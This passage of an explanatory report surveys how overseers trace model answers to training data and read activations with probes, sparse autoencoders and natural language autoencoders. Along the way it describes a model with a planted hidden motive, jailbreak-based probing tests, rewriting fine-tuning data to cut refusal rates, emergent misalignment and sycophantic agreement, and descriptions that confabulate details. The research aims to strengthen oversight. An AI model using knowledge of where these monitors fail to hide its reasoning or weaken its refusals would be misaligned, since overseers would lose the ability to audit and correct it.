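| Question words that must stay with their noun | "Which girls ran?" / "Which ran girls?" | 58.7%, 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
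| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself" / "The boy hurt herself" | 75.0%, 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC did best on all four rules, but its precision ranged from 86% down to 30%. Part of the shortfall comes from the test. For question words, the filter caught only 62% of the relevant sentences in a hand-checked sample, so a sentence that taught the rule could count as a miss. The full model also did little better than guessing on that rule, so it probably got some of the questions it had "learned" right by chance. Neither problem applies to reflexive pronouns, where the filter looked for the words themselves and the full model had clearly learned something.

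The researchers compared the influence methods with BM25, a standard keyword search that makes no use of the model. BM25 scores a document by adding up a contribution from each word of the query:

score = Σ weight(*w*) × *f* / (*f* + *K*)

Here *f* is the number of times the document contains the word *w*, and *K* is a number that grows with the length of the document. Rare words get more weight. In a collection of a million documents, a word has a weight of about 9.2 if it occurs in 100 of them and 0.7 if it occurs in half. In a question about the daily limit for acetaminophen, the drug's name would therefore count for far more than "day". Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. With a typical *K* of 1.2, one occurrence gives the document 45% of the word's weight, and ten give it 89%.

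BM25 reached 100% on reflexive pronouns because the sentences that illustrate the rule all contain a word like "himself". It matched K-FAC on question words and did worse than the best influence method on the other two rules.

These figures come from ranking training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone worked nearly as well for quantifiers and question words, but much worse for reflexives and words like "anymore". An overseer may therefore need an alternative answer for comparison, such as 3,000 mg for the dose, and many claims have no obvious alternative.

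Most of the remaining sentences in K-FAC's top ten had some grammatical connection to the question. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could rank highly for "the boy hurt himself" because it also links a pronoun to the boy. For the negation rule, the top ten included sentences with a negation but no "anymore".

### Facts that survive the loss of their sentences

For facts, Sindlinger and colleagues used BEAR, a benchmark of 7,731 facts that each link two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. BEAR presents each fact in three differently worded templates, and the model has to choose the missing entity from 5 to 60 candidates. A fact counts as correct only if the model chooses correctly all three times. The researchers kept the facts whose two entities appear together in at least ten training sentences, which left 601 for Common Corpus and 3,221 for Wikipedia.

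At best, 35% of the top ten sentences for the Common Corpus facts mentioned both entities, and 26% for the Wikipedia facts. This is far better than chance. If 100 sentences out of five million mention both entities, a random set of ten will include one of them about once in 5,000 tries. But most of the top ten sentences did not mention both entities, so they are far from a list of sources for the fact.

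In K-FAC's top ten for the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences mentioned only one of the two entities and 19% mentioned both. The share that stated the fact may be even lower than 19%, because a sentence can mention Paris and France without saying that one is the capital of the other. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", and most of these also named one of the entities. A few sentences had the right relation but the wrong entity, such as a statement about the capital of Germany for a question about France.

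For the filtered models, the researchers deleted every sentence that mentioned both entities in a fact the full model had learned. If an entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions, they also deleted sentences that mentioned it without the other. This removed 0.6% of the Common Corpus sentences and 1.2% of the Wikipedia sentences. Surprisingly, accuracy fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% on Common Corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% on Wikipedia.

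These net figures combine losses with gains. The full Wikipedia model had learned 659 facts. The filtered model got 398 of them right (60%) and lost the other 261, but it also gained 158 facts that the full model had missed. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to competition between answers. For example, with the sentences about Warsaw removed, Warsaw no longer competed strongly with Prague as the answer to a question about the capital of the Czech Republic. Some of the gains and losses may also be due to chance, since the two models saw their data in different orders and the researchers trained each one only once.

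A fact could survive filtering in several ways. The filter may have missed unusual spellings or nicknames. The model may have worked the answer out from related facts. Or it may have guessed the candidate that is much more common in the training text than the others, in which case it didn't need to know the fact to answer correctly.

A model's belief doesn't have to come from pages that state it. If a developer deleted every page that gives 4,000 mg as the daily limit for acetaminophen, the model might still infer that limit from pages that say to take no more than eight 500 mg tablets a day. Likewise, deleting the pages that state a wrong claim may not stop the model from believing it.

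### Indirect evidence or error

When a sentence that mentions only one entity tops the ranking, the ranking may be wrong, or the sentence may have helped teach the fact. There is evidence for both explanations.

Dai and colleagues' models were worse at grammar when trained without sentences that gave only indirect evidence about it, which supports the idea that models learn from such evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier experiments for and against this idea. Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from the training data and found that models still learned the construction from related ones. Miyu Oba and colleagues inserted invented words into training sentences and found that models learned from direct examples of a pattern but not from indirect ones.

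The scoring in the controlled study also penalizes indirect evidence. For rarer entities, the researchers trained the filtered model without sentences that mentioned only one entity. But when such a sentence appeared in the top ten, they counted it as a miss.

Individual cases show how a passage could support an answer indirectly. Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to trace facts in a model with eight billion weights. The model correctly completed a sentence about where Alemayehu Shumye died with Addis Ababa, the capital of Ethiopia. The passage TrackStar ranked highest was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have learned nothing about Shumye and based its answer on his Ethiopian first name. For a question about another man's native language, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a sensible guess.

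Other cases look like plain errors. The top passage for the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit advertised a podcast about comics and the film *Happy Gilmore*. When the model wrongly gave English as the language of the word "Présent", one of the top passages was a web page repeating "Sorry, this entry is only available in" followed by lists of languages. Chang and colleagues suspect that long, repetitive passages score highly by accumulating many weak similarities. Very short sentences had a similar advantage in the controlled study, because scaling all gradients to the same length gives a single name more weight when the sentence is short.

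To decide between the two explanations, researchers could delete the highest-ranked sentences that mention only one entity from one copy of the data, delete an equal number of similar sentences with low scores from another copy, and retrain on each. The controlled study did not do this. Without that experiment, an overseer who finds a passage about a professor in California can't tell from the score whether the passage taught the model something or ranked highly by accident. In either case, the passage can't serve as a source for the claim.

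### Stating a fact and strengthening an answer

Chang and colleagues measured the difference between text that states a fact and text that affects the model. They searched all 365 million passages of C4, the web collection used to train their model, for passages relevant to 5,415 facts. To test whether a search method found text that states the fact, they had another model judge whether each passage supported the fact, and recorded the rank of the first one that did. If that rank is 4, the method scores 1/4 for that fact, and its average score over all facts is the mean reciprocal rank. To measure the effect on the model, they trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and checked how much the probability of the right answer rose.

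| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko (compares passages by meaning) | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11% |

BM25 was much better at finding text that states the fact, but TrackStar's passages had two and a half times as much effect on the model. In a smaller test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, Chang and colleagues also tried the sentences already labelled as stating each fact. A training step on one of these raised the answer's probability by 0.52% on average, compared with 0.90% for TrackStar's choices. So BM25's retrieval errors don't fully explain the gap, and text that states a fact outright is often not the text that affects the model most.

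This measure of effect favours TrackStar, though, because comparing gradients roughly estimates the effect of one extra training step. The extra step also comes at the end of training. If the model learned early on that Munich is in Germany, another passage about it will barely change the answer. Chang and colleagues suggest that this may be why supporting passages rank lower for the most common facts. A passage that taught the model the fact could therefore rank low and show little effect in the test.

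BM25's lead also depends on the wording of the questions, because supporting text usually shares names with the question and a keyword search looks for shared words. In *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for data attribution, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this advantage by replacing entities in the supporting text with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft. The text then taught a false fact, and shared words were less useful for finding it. The table shows what share of the supporting examples each method placed in its top 50.

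| Model | BM25 | Similarity of activations | Similarity of gradients, scaled to equal length | Similarity of gradients, unscaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 30.5% | 37.6% | 49.3% | 46.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23.6% | 55.2% | 58.4% | 46.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.3% | 62.5% | 62.6% | 22.6% |

In Jiao and colleagues' experiments, gradient methods mostly beat BM25, the reverse of Chang and colleagues' result. But the unscaled version did worse than BM25 on the largest model. On that model, comparing activations worked as well as comparing gradients, so the advantage over BM25 may come from matching meaning rather than estimating cause. Jiao and colleagues also retrained models without the examples that the attribution methods ranked highest. This changed the models' factual answers more than removing examples chosen by other methods.

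An overseer's choice between a keyword search and an influence estimate depends on the error they suspect. A keyword search takes far less computing, and it is likely to find the source if the model repeats a false claim from a web page in much the same words. It may miss the source if the training text worded the claim differently or mentioned it only indirectly.

Attribution methods had no general advantage on the benchmark's other tasks. When Jiao and colleagues used them to find toxic training examples, they did fairly well until the data also included safe refusals of toxic requests. The average precision of LESS, a gradient method, then fell from 0.70 to 0.48 on Llama-3.2-1B, while that of WildGuard, a classifier applied directly to the text, only fell from 0.83 to 0.82. The attribution methods had failed to separate examples that looked alike but taught the model opposite things. An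 overseer tracing the dose could have the same problem if a page that corrects the 4,000 mg figure ranks alongside pages that recommend it.

### Answers that a model works out

Models also give answers that they could not have read anywhere, such as the result of a new calculation. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) compares such answers with factual ones. The researchers used EK-FAC to rank five million pretraining documents for two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, and the researchers looked for each answer in the 500 top-ranked documents.

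They found the answer for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. Some of the documents were in Spanish or Portuguese, which a keyword search in English would have missed. For the mathematical questions, they found it only twice with the smaller model, each time by combining steps from separate documents, and never with the larger one.

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found the answer to at least one step in training documents outside the 500 most influential. The most influential documents tended to show a method instead. When a model had to find the slope of a line through two points, the 100 most influential documents included a formula for the slope or code that computes it for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence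 the others, even when the numbers differed, while for most factual questions the influential documents differed from one question to the next.

This is the best case for treating indirect evidence as a real cause. A page that teaches the order of operations is a better explanation for how a model learned to work out (7 − 4) × 7 than a page with that exact sum on it. Ruis and colleagues also tested questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning, and mostly did not see the same pattern, so similar wording doesn't explain the whole pattern.

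The main weakness is that the five million sampled documents, which contain 2.5 billion tokens, are a small part of the pretraining data. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the sample could have missed rare documents that were most influential for the mathematical questions, and that these might contain the answers, but they think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. For the factual questions, the sample may also have missed the page from which a model learned an obscure date.

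### Small models and large ones

The controlled study needed models small enough to train many times, and its largest model has less than a twentieth as many weights as Chang and colleagues'. Evidence is mixed on how far the controlled study's percentages apply to the models people use.

Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar's top passages became more likely to state the fact as their models grew from 154 million to 8 billion weights and as training went on. This suggests the lists could become more useful in larger models. But Grosse and colleagues found that larger models draw on text with a more abstract connection to the answer. There is a hint of this in the controlled study too, where precision for reflexive pronouns was higher in models trained on less text, and related constructions took up more of the top ten as the amount of text grew. In Ruis and colleagues' study, the answer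 turned up less often for the larger model, though they think this is because its questions were more obscure.

### Agreement between methods

If several methods produced similar rankings, an overseer would have some reason to trust them even without retraining. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods from four families, which rely on gradients, the model's internal states, a separate model that represents the meaning of a text, or shared words. The researchers fine-tuned seven open models on five datasets and, in each case, scored the same 1,000 random documents with every method.

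The rank correlation between gradient methods and methods based on meaning was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing is right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods from the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only between methods based on shared words and methods based on meaning.

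Even within the gradient family, agreement may be weaker than these figures suggest. Plain gradient similarity and the inverse-Hessian method had almost no rank correlation on average, yet each predicted the other's choices well. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that the two methods agree about which documents matter more. However, their test fits a separate prediction rule for each query, and a rule based on a single score can only keep the first method's order or reverse it. High accuracy with a near-zero average correlation therefore suggests that the two methods rank documents in the same order for some queries and in the opposite order for others.

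The comparison shows that the list of influential examples depends largely on the choice of method, but without ground truth it can't show which family of methods is right. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could try several methods and report the one that supports their preferred claim. A developer who wanted to deny that a particular leaflet had shaped the dose answer might well find a method that ranks it low.

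### Rewriting influential examples

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing influential fine-tuning examples changes the behaviour of four open models with one to seven billion weights. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They ranked the training examples by their influence on abstention and selected 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking. One of the examples ranked most helpful asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response explained that a fictional character doesn't have one.

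Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak, inconsistent effects on abstention, sometimes in the opposite direction from what the scores predicted. The researchers then kept the questions but replaced the responses with ones that either declined to answer or answered anyway. This moved abstention strongly in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting the same number of random examples did.

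They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests on OLMo2-7B. On HarmBench, a set of such requests, the original model scored 0.841, where higher is safer. Deleting either the examples ranked as most helpful or those ranked as most harmful gave 0.825. Rewriting the helpful examples so that they complied with requests cut the score to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for rewriting random examples. On two other sets of harmful requests, though, rewriting random examples reduced safety about as much or more.

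These results suggest that a high influence score can identify a training example that would change the model a great deal if its content were different, even if the example as written makes little difference. That is useful to a developer who wants to change the model's behaviour, but it is weak evidence that the example taught the behaviour. The examples may still have taught it even though deleting them made little difference, because other fine-tuning examples or the pretraining data may have taught the same thing.

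Luo and colleagues studied behaviours with a clear opposite and did not test facts. The equivalent test for the acetaminophen answer would be to change 4,000 mg to 3,000 mg in the highest-ranked documents and retrain the model. But if those documents resemble the ones in the controlled study, many would mention the drug without giving a dose, so there would be no figure to change.

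## How probes, sparse features and text decoders read concepts from activations

Even without training data, a developer can examine the activations that a model produces while it writes "4,000 mg". Researchers mainly use three tools for this. A linear probe scores one property that they choose in advance, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) lists the features active at that moment, and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes the activation in sentences. An overseer can learn far more from a written description than from a probe score, but the description is also much harder to check.

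| Tool | Input | Training | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | An activation | Activations with labels, such as "true" and "false" | A score for one property | It detects something that merely accompanies the property |
| SAE | An activation | Many activations without labels | A few active features out of thousands or millions | It has no feature for the concept that matters |
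| NLA | An activation | Many activations without labels, after a start on summaries by another model | A few short paragraphs | It gives false details |

### Linear probes

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation **a** by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant *b*:

score = **w** · **a** + *b*

A positive score means the probe detects the property. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability. For example, a toy model might have activations of only two numbers, and a probe for true statements might have **w** = (2, −1) and *b* = −0.5. The activation (1.5, 0.5) then scores 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, which is a probability of 0.88. The activation (0.5, 1.5) scores 1 − 1.5 − 0.5 = −1, which is a probability of 0.27.

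To train the probe, researchers record the model's activations on statements they have labelled true or false. They then adjust **w** and *b* so that the probe's probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, without changing the model's weights.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, so a probe can fit even meaningless labels. With 4,000 numbers per activation and 2,000 labelled examples, a linear probe can almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels came from coin tosses. Researchers therefore test probes on new examples. But if the same words occur in the training and test examples, a probe may do well just by memorizing which words go with which label.

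John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure this kind of memorization. Researchers give each word a random label, use the same label wherever the word appears, and train an identical probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorizing them. If a probe for drug names is 95% accurate and the control probe is 60% accurate, the activations probably do represent something about drugs. If the control probe is 93% accurate, the drug probe's accuracy mostly reflects how much it can memorize.

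### Information that a model doesn't use

Even a probe that passes a control task may be reading information that the model doesn't use for its answer, because an activation also contains details of the prompt and information for predicting later words.

In the toy model, suppose the later layers compute the preference for "4,000" over "3,000" as *a*₁ + 2*a*₂. For the activation (1.5, 0.5), this preference is 2.5. Adding the probe's direction (2, −1) gives (3.5, −0.5), which raises the probe's score from 2 to 7. The preference is still 2.5, so moving the activation far towards "true" does not change the dose.

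A probe can end up with such a direction because it is trained only to separate the two classes. Suppose the first number is higher by 1 for true statements, and longer sentences raise both numbers, the second twice as much as the first. The best probe gives the second number a negative weight to cancel out the effect of length. The difference between the average true activation and the average false one is (1, 0), and adding that to an activation does change the preference, by 1.

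Something similar may happen in real models. In a 2025 online discussion between Sam Marks of Anthropic and other researchers, one commenter reported that trained probes classified well, but mostly by relying on spurious correlations, and that their directions were no use for changing or removing the property. The commenter found that the difference between class averages worked well both for classification and for changing the model's behaviour.

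### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what researchers thought to look for. An SAE needs no labels, and it tries to break each activation into parts that people can understand. Single numbers in an activation rarely correspond to single concepts, so the SAE looks for directions instead, and it usually has many more directions than the activation has numbers. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, used dictionaries of about 16,000 features. They give the standard design as an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

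**h** = ReLU(*W*₁**a** + **b**₁)

**â** = *W*₂**h** + **b**₂

loss = ‖**a** − **â**‖² + λ(*h*₁ + *h*₂ + …)

The encoder turns the activation **a** into a list **h** with one strength per feature, and ReLU sets every negative strength to zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds the results to get **â**, a reconstruction of the activation. The first part of the loss penalizes reconstruction errors. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two.

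For example, a dictionary might contain the directions (1, 0) for "drug dosage", (0.6, 0.8) for "liver damage" and (0, 1) for "official limits". The activation (1.6, 0.8) is the sum of "drug dosage" and "liver damage", each with a strength of 1. It is also the sum of "drug dosage" with a strength of 1.6 and "official limits" with a strength of 0.8. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the strengths add up to 2 in the first and 2.4 in the second, so the penalty favours the first, which includes "liver damage". The concepts an overseer sees therefore depend on the dictionary and the penalty as well as the activation.

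After training, the features are numbered but have no labels. To label one, researchers show a language model texts that activate the feature and have it draft a description. The language model then uses the description to predict which new texts will activate the feature, and the accuracy of these predictions is the feature's interpretability score. The label describes the inputs that activate the feature, which may differ from the feature's effect on the output of the model being studied.

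An SAE's average score can also be misleading. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, point out that the average gives a rare feature the same weight as one that is active all the time. An SAE can therefore score well even if its most common features make no sense.

### Missing concepts and simple alternatives

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers have tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. Explained variance is 0% for a tool that always guesses the average activation and 100% for a perfect reconstruction. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the features.

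A feature can also fail to activate on some examples of its concept. In feature absorption, a specific feature activates in place of a general one, so a "medicine" feature might not activate on the word "acetaminophen" because that drug has its own feature. An overseer who used the "medicine" feature to search for answers about medicine would then miss an answer about acetaminophen.

The features an SAE learns depend on the text used to train it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained an SAE on generic text and applied it to a model with a planted hidden motive. Auditors found features for some of the resulting habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the motive.

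In 2025, Smith and colleagues tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They trained probes on about 4,000 requests. Some included jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and others asked for something innocent, such as the number of words in a harmful text. The main test used different datasets, jailbreaks and innocent tasks from the training set.

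An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on new kinds of requests. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of requests but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes also did worse when Smith and colleagues trained them on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some relevant information.

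*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* covers many more probing tasks, chosen to be difficult in ways that might favour SAEs. SAE probes sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve results. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers say their early results often looked promising until they found a stronger simple method to compare with.

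### The argument over SAEs

Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour, and SAE features had helped them find formatting differences in their own dataset that would have given probes a shortcut. But the similar study found that simpler methods could do this too.

Marks objected that the probing test did not measure how well SAEs break activations into concepts. Even a perfect SAE might not help a probe generalize, because a classifier that depends on only a few concepts won't necessarily work better on new data. Marks thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features, for instance by excluding those irrelevant to the task. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that the probing result was only one of several disappointments, and that useful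 applications should be easier to find if SAEs were as good as people had hoped.

The probing test also assumes that the model's concept of harmful intent matches the dataset's. If the two differ slightly, a supervised probe can fit the dataset's version, while an SAE may have correctly found the model's own. Another commenter suggested testing whether features predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request. That would be more relevant to an overseer than agreement with human labels.

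In December 2025 the team announced a broader change of strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and now recommended choosing a measurable task related to safety, trying simple methods such as prompting and probing, and developing more complex ones only if those fail. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says the aim is to have an impact on safety problems that researchers can study in today's models. A commenter on the post argues that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work, so choosing research by its expected uses may exclude the most important discoveries.

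The June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls SAEs a valuable tool and presents a new version that averages over whole turns of a conversation. That endorsement doesn't settle how SAEs compare with linear probes. An overseer who already knows which property to look for, and has labelled examples of it, should probably start with a probe. An SAE makes more sense when the overseer doesn't know what to look for.

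### Testing whether a feature causes an answer

To test whether the "official limits" feature contributed to the 4,000 mg answer, researchers can change its strength and watch the output. Ablation removes the feature. Mean ablation does this by replacing the feature's strength with its average over many other prompts, and researchers then measure how much the loss on the answer rises. A large rise means the answer depended on the feature. A small rise is harder to interpret because another feature may carry the same information, just as deleting one of several hundred web pages that give the same dose may not change the answer.

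Steering adds a feature instead:

new **a** = **a** + α*m***d**

Here **d** is the feature's direction, *m* is a typical scale for the feature, such as its highest observed strength, and α sets the strength of the push. Even if a push along **d** changes the answer and a random push does not, the feature may have played no part in the original answer. For example, strengthening the "official limits" feature could make the model mention regulators in reply to almost any question.

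Ablating features one by one is slow. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, typically work at OpenAI with an SAE of two million features, so ablating them all would require two million extra runs of the model for each token. Gradient attribution estimates all the effects from a single gradient. If **g** is the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to the activation, and **ā** is the average activation, then

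rise in loss from removing the feature ≈ −(**g** · **d**) × ((**a** − **ā**) · **d**)

If the activation lies at 3 along the feature's direction, the average is 1, and **g** · **d** is −0.2, the estimate is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. A rise of 0.4 in the loss would lower the answer's probability from 0.60 to about 0.40. The estimate is large only for a feature that is both unusually active and able to raise the answer's probability. Selecting features by the gradient alone would also include those that could have raised that probability but were barely active.

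Like the influence formula, attribution estimates effects by linear extrapolation from the model's current state. If the model is already almost certain of its answer, small changes barely affect the loss and the estimate is close to zero, even if removing the feature completely would change the answer. Researchers therefore often use attribution to shortlist features and then test them by steering.

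### Clear labels and useful features

A feature that people can easily interpret may not change the model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained 90 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on three open models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They compared each SAE's interpretability score with its steering score. For the steering score, a language model judged whether the steered text expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

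More interpretable sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also tended to be better for steering, with a rank correlation of 0.298. This means the more interpretable SAE in a pair was better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest (0.54) among SAEs with about 50 active features per token, and there was no clear correlation among those with 520 or more.

Wang and colleagues then kept only the features that most changed how concentrated the model's next-word probabilities were. This raised the average steering scores from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, out of a possible 2. More interpretable SAEs did not improve more than others (correlation −0.07). They conclude that the link between interpretability and usefulness disappears for the best steering features. But they measured percentage improvement, so the more interpretable SAEs may still have steered better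 after the selection.

A note in Anthropic's May 2026 *Circuits Updates* reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour.

### Features that differ between two models

When fine-tuning gives a model a bad habit, it is natural to look for the features whose activity changed most. OpenAI researchers did this in earlier work on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. They then used steering to test the features they selected.

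Dupre la Tour and Mossing explain that this selection can miss the cause, because fine-tuning on health questions may strengthen many features related to medicine, whether or not they make the answers worse. Their alternative uses only the faulty model. They collect a bad answer and a good answer to the same prompt, calculate each feature's attribution to both, and take the difference. The numbers in the table are invented.

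| Feature | Increase in strength after fine-tuning | Attribution to the bad answer | Attribution to the good answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Medical terms" | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| "Provocative language" | 1 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

Comparing the two models would rank "medical terms" first, even though that concept supports the good and bad answers equally. Ranking by the difference in attribution puts "provocative language" first instead, because it favours the bad answer over the good one.

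Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried both methods on a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of answers, and on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have, using 148 pairs. They then steered each model with the top 100 features from each method. In both cases, more of the features chosen by attribution could increase or reduce the bad behaviour than of those chosen by the other method, and their average effect was larger. The comparison is fairly convincing because steering measures the features' effects separately from the attribution scores.

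Steering with one feature increased misaligned behaviour by 53% and undesirable agreement by 40%, the largest increase in each among the features tested. GPT-5 described the texts that most activated this feature as long political arguments and emotional public commentary, but it described the text the model wrote under steering as provocative, aggressive and incendiary. An overseer who saw only the first description could easily have dismissed the feature as a sign of political content.

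### Turning activations into text

NLAs describe activations in free text instead of using an SAE's fixed dictionary. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' design, both parts of an NLA start as copies of the model under study. The describer, which they call the activation verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt with the activation inserted in place of one token, and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor, which has only the model's earlier layers, tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone.

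An untrained describer produces nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read many pieces of text and describe what a model might be thinking at the end of each. They then trained the describer to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions.

Reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with high rewards more likely, then improves the describer. It writes several descriptions of an activation **a**, and each earns the reward

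reward = −‖**a** − **â**‖²

where **â** is the activation that the reconstructor produces from that description. The reconstructor meanwhile trains to bring **â** closer to **a**. An extra penalty helps to keep the text readable.

If the average squared distance of activations from their mean is 0.5, and the average squared reconstruction error is 0.15, the NLA explains 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 70% of the variance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs explained 30 to 40% after the summaries and later reached 60 to 80%.

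NLAs require a lot of computing. One training run for a model with 27 billion weights took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Once trained, the describer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so an overseer can run it on selected parts of a long transcript but not on every token.

### False details and reliable themes

The reward doesn't depend on whether a description is true. The describer never sees the prompt, only the activation, so researchers can check its claims about the prompt against the original text. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), one description refers to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model to pick out and judge such claims for the NLA of Claude Opus 4.6. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the shares that the text supported:

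| Type of claim | Supported by the text |
|---|---|
| Theme, such as Korean dynastic history | 64% |
| Named person, place or work | 28% |
| Specific detail, such as a quotation | 24% |

Most of the false claims were related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA generated the name of a real chronicle that was from the same period but not mentioned in the passage. Such an error may reduce the reward only slightly, because activations for similar subjects tend to be close together. For example, a description of the acetaminophen answer that mentioned ibuprofen by mistake could still let the reconstructor produce nearly the right activation, while a description about football probably would not.

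Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but this difference was too noisy to check a single claim. They advise overseers to look for repeated themes and to confirm anything important by another method.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still explain it wrongly. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this by using the reconstructor of one natural language autoencoder (NLA) to measure how well descriptions matched an activation. The NLA's description matched its activation better than descriptions of other conversations in all 320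 comparisons. It matched better than a copy of itself with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. The test assumed that the original description was true, although it may have contained errors.

In an even harsher test, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* began training an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on deliberately false summaries written by Claude. After reinforcement learning, this NLA explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal one, but only 0.7% of its claims were plausible. Reinforcement learning also made the normal NLA less plausible, reducing its share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%.

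They had trained on 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as Anthropic's researchers used. The false summaries still tended to quote the last word of the text correctly, which may have been enough for much of the reconstruction. Training did remove some errors. When the researchers made every summary end with a call to destroy Carthage, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. It took up space without helping to distinguish activations, whereas a false detail that varies with the text can help the reconstructor.

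*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* supports this explanation. In an NLA for a model with 27 billion weights, about 90% of the specific claims had no support in the text, but swapping names, numbers and quotations for others of the same kind still lowered the explained variance by 22 percentage points. Rewriting the topics and style lowered it by 7. This may not conflict with the finding that true claims matter more, because swapping a detail is different from deleting it. One swap changed "Bing Maps" to "Stripe Payment", which changes the theme as well as the name.

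### Rewards for accurate descriptions

The same post describes a possible remedy, an extra reward for names and numbers that appear in the original text. The reward raised the share of such details from 12% to 42% without reducing the variance explained. The check uses only exact matches, so it can confirm that "4,000 mg" is present but not that a claim about it is correct.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a language model to reward true claims and penalize false ones in the descriptions written by a natural language autoencoder (NLA). When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For a text about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary NLA wrongly named UC Berkeley and Loyola, while the NLA trained with the reward mentioned only a "likely university setting". Adding the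 reward for just the last 50 steps made the claims substantially more accurate and only slightly vaguer.

Across 12 training runs, all of Bazzani and Mossing's measures improved in the first 100 steps. With further training, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about how the model solved mathematics problems and when a book was written.

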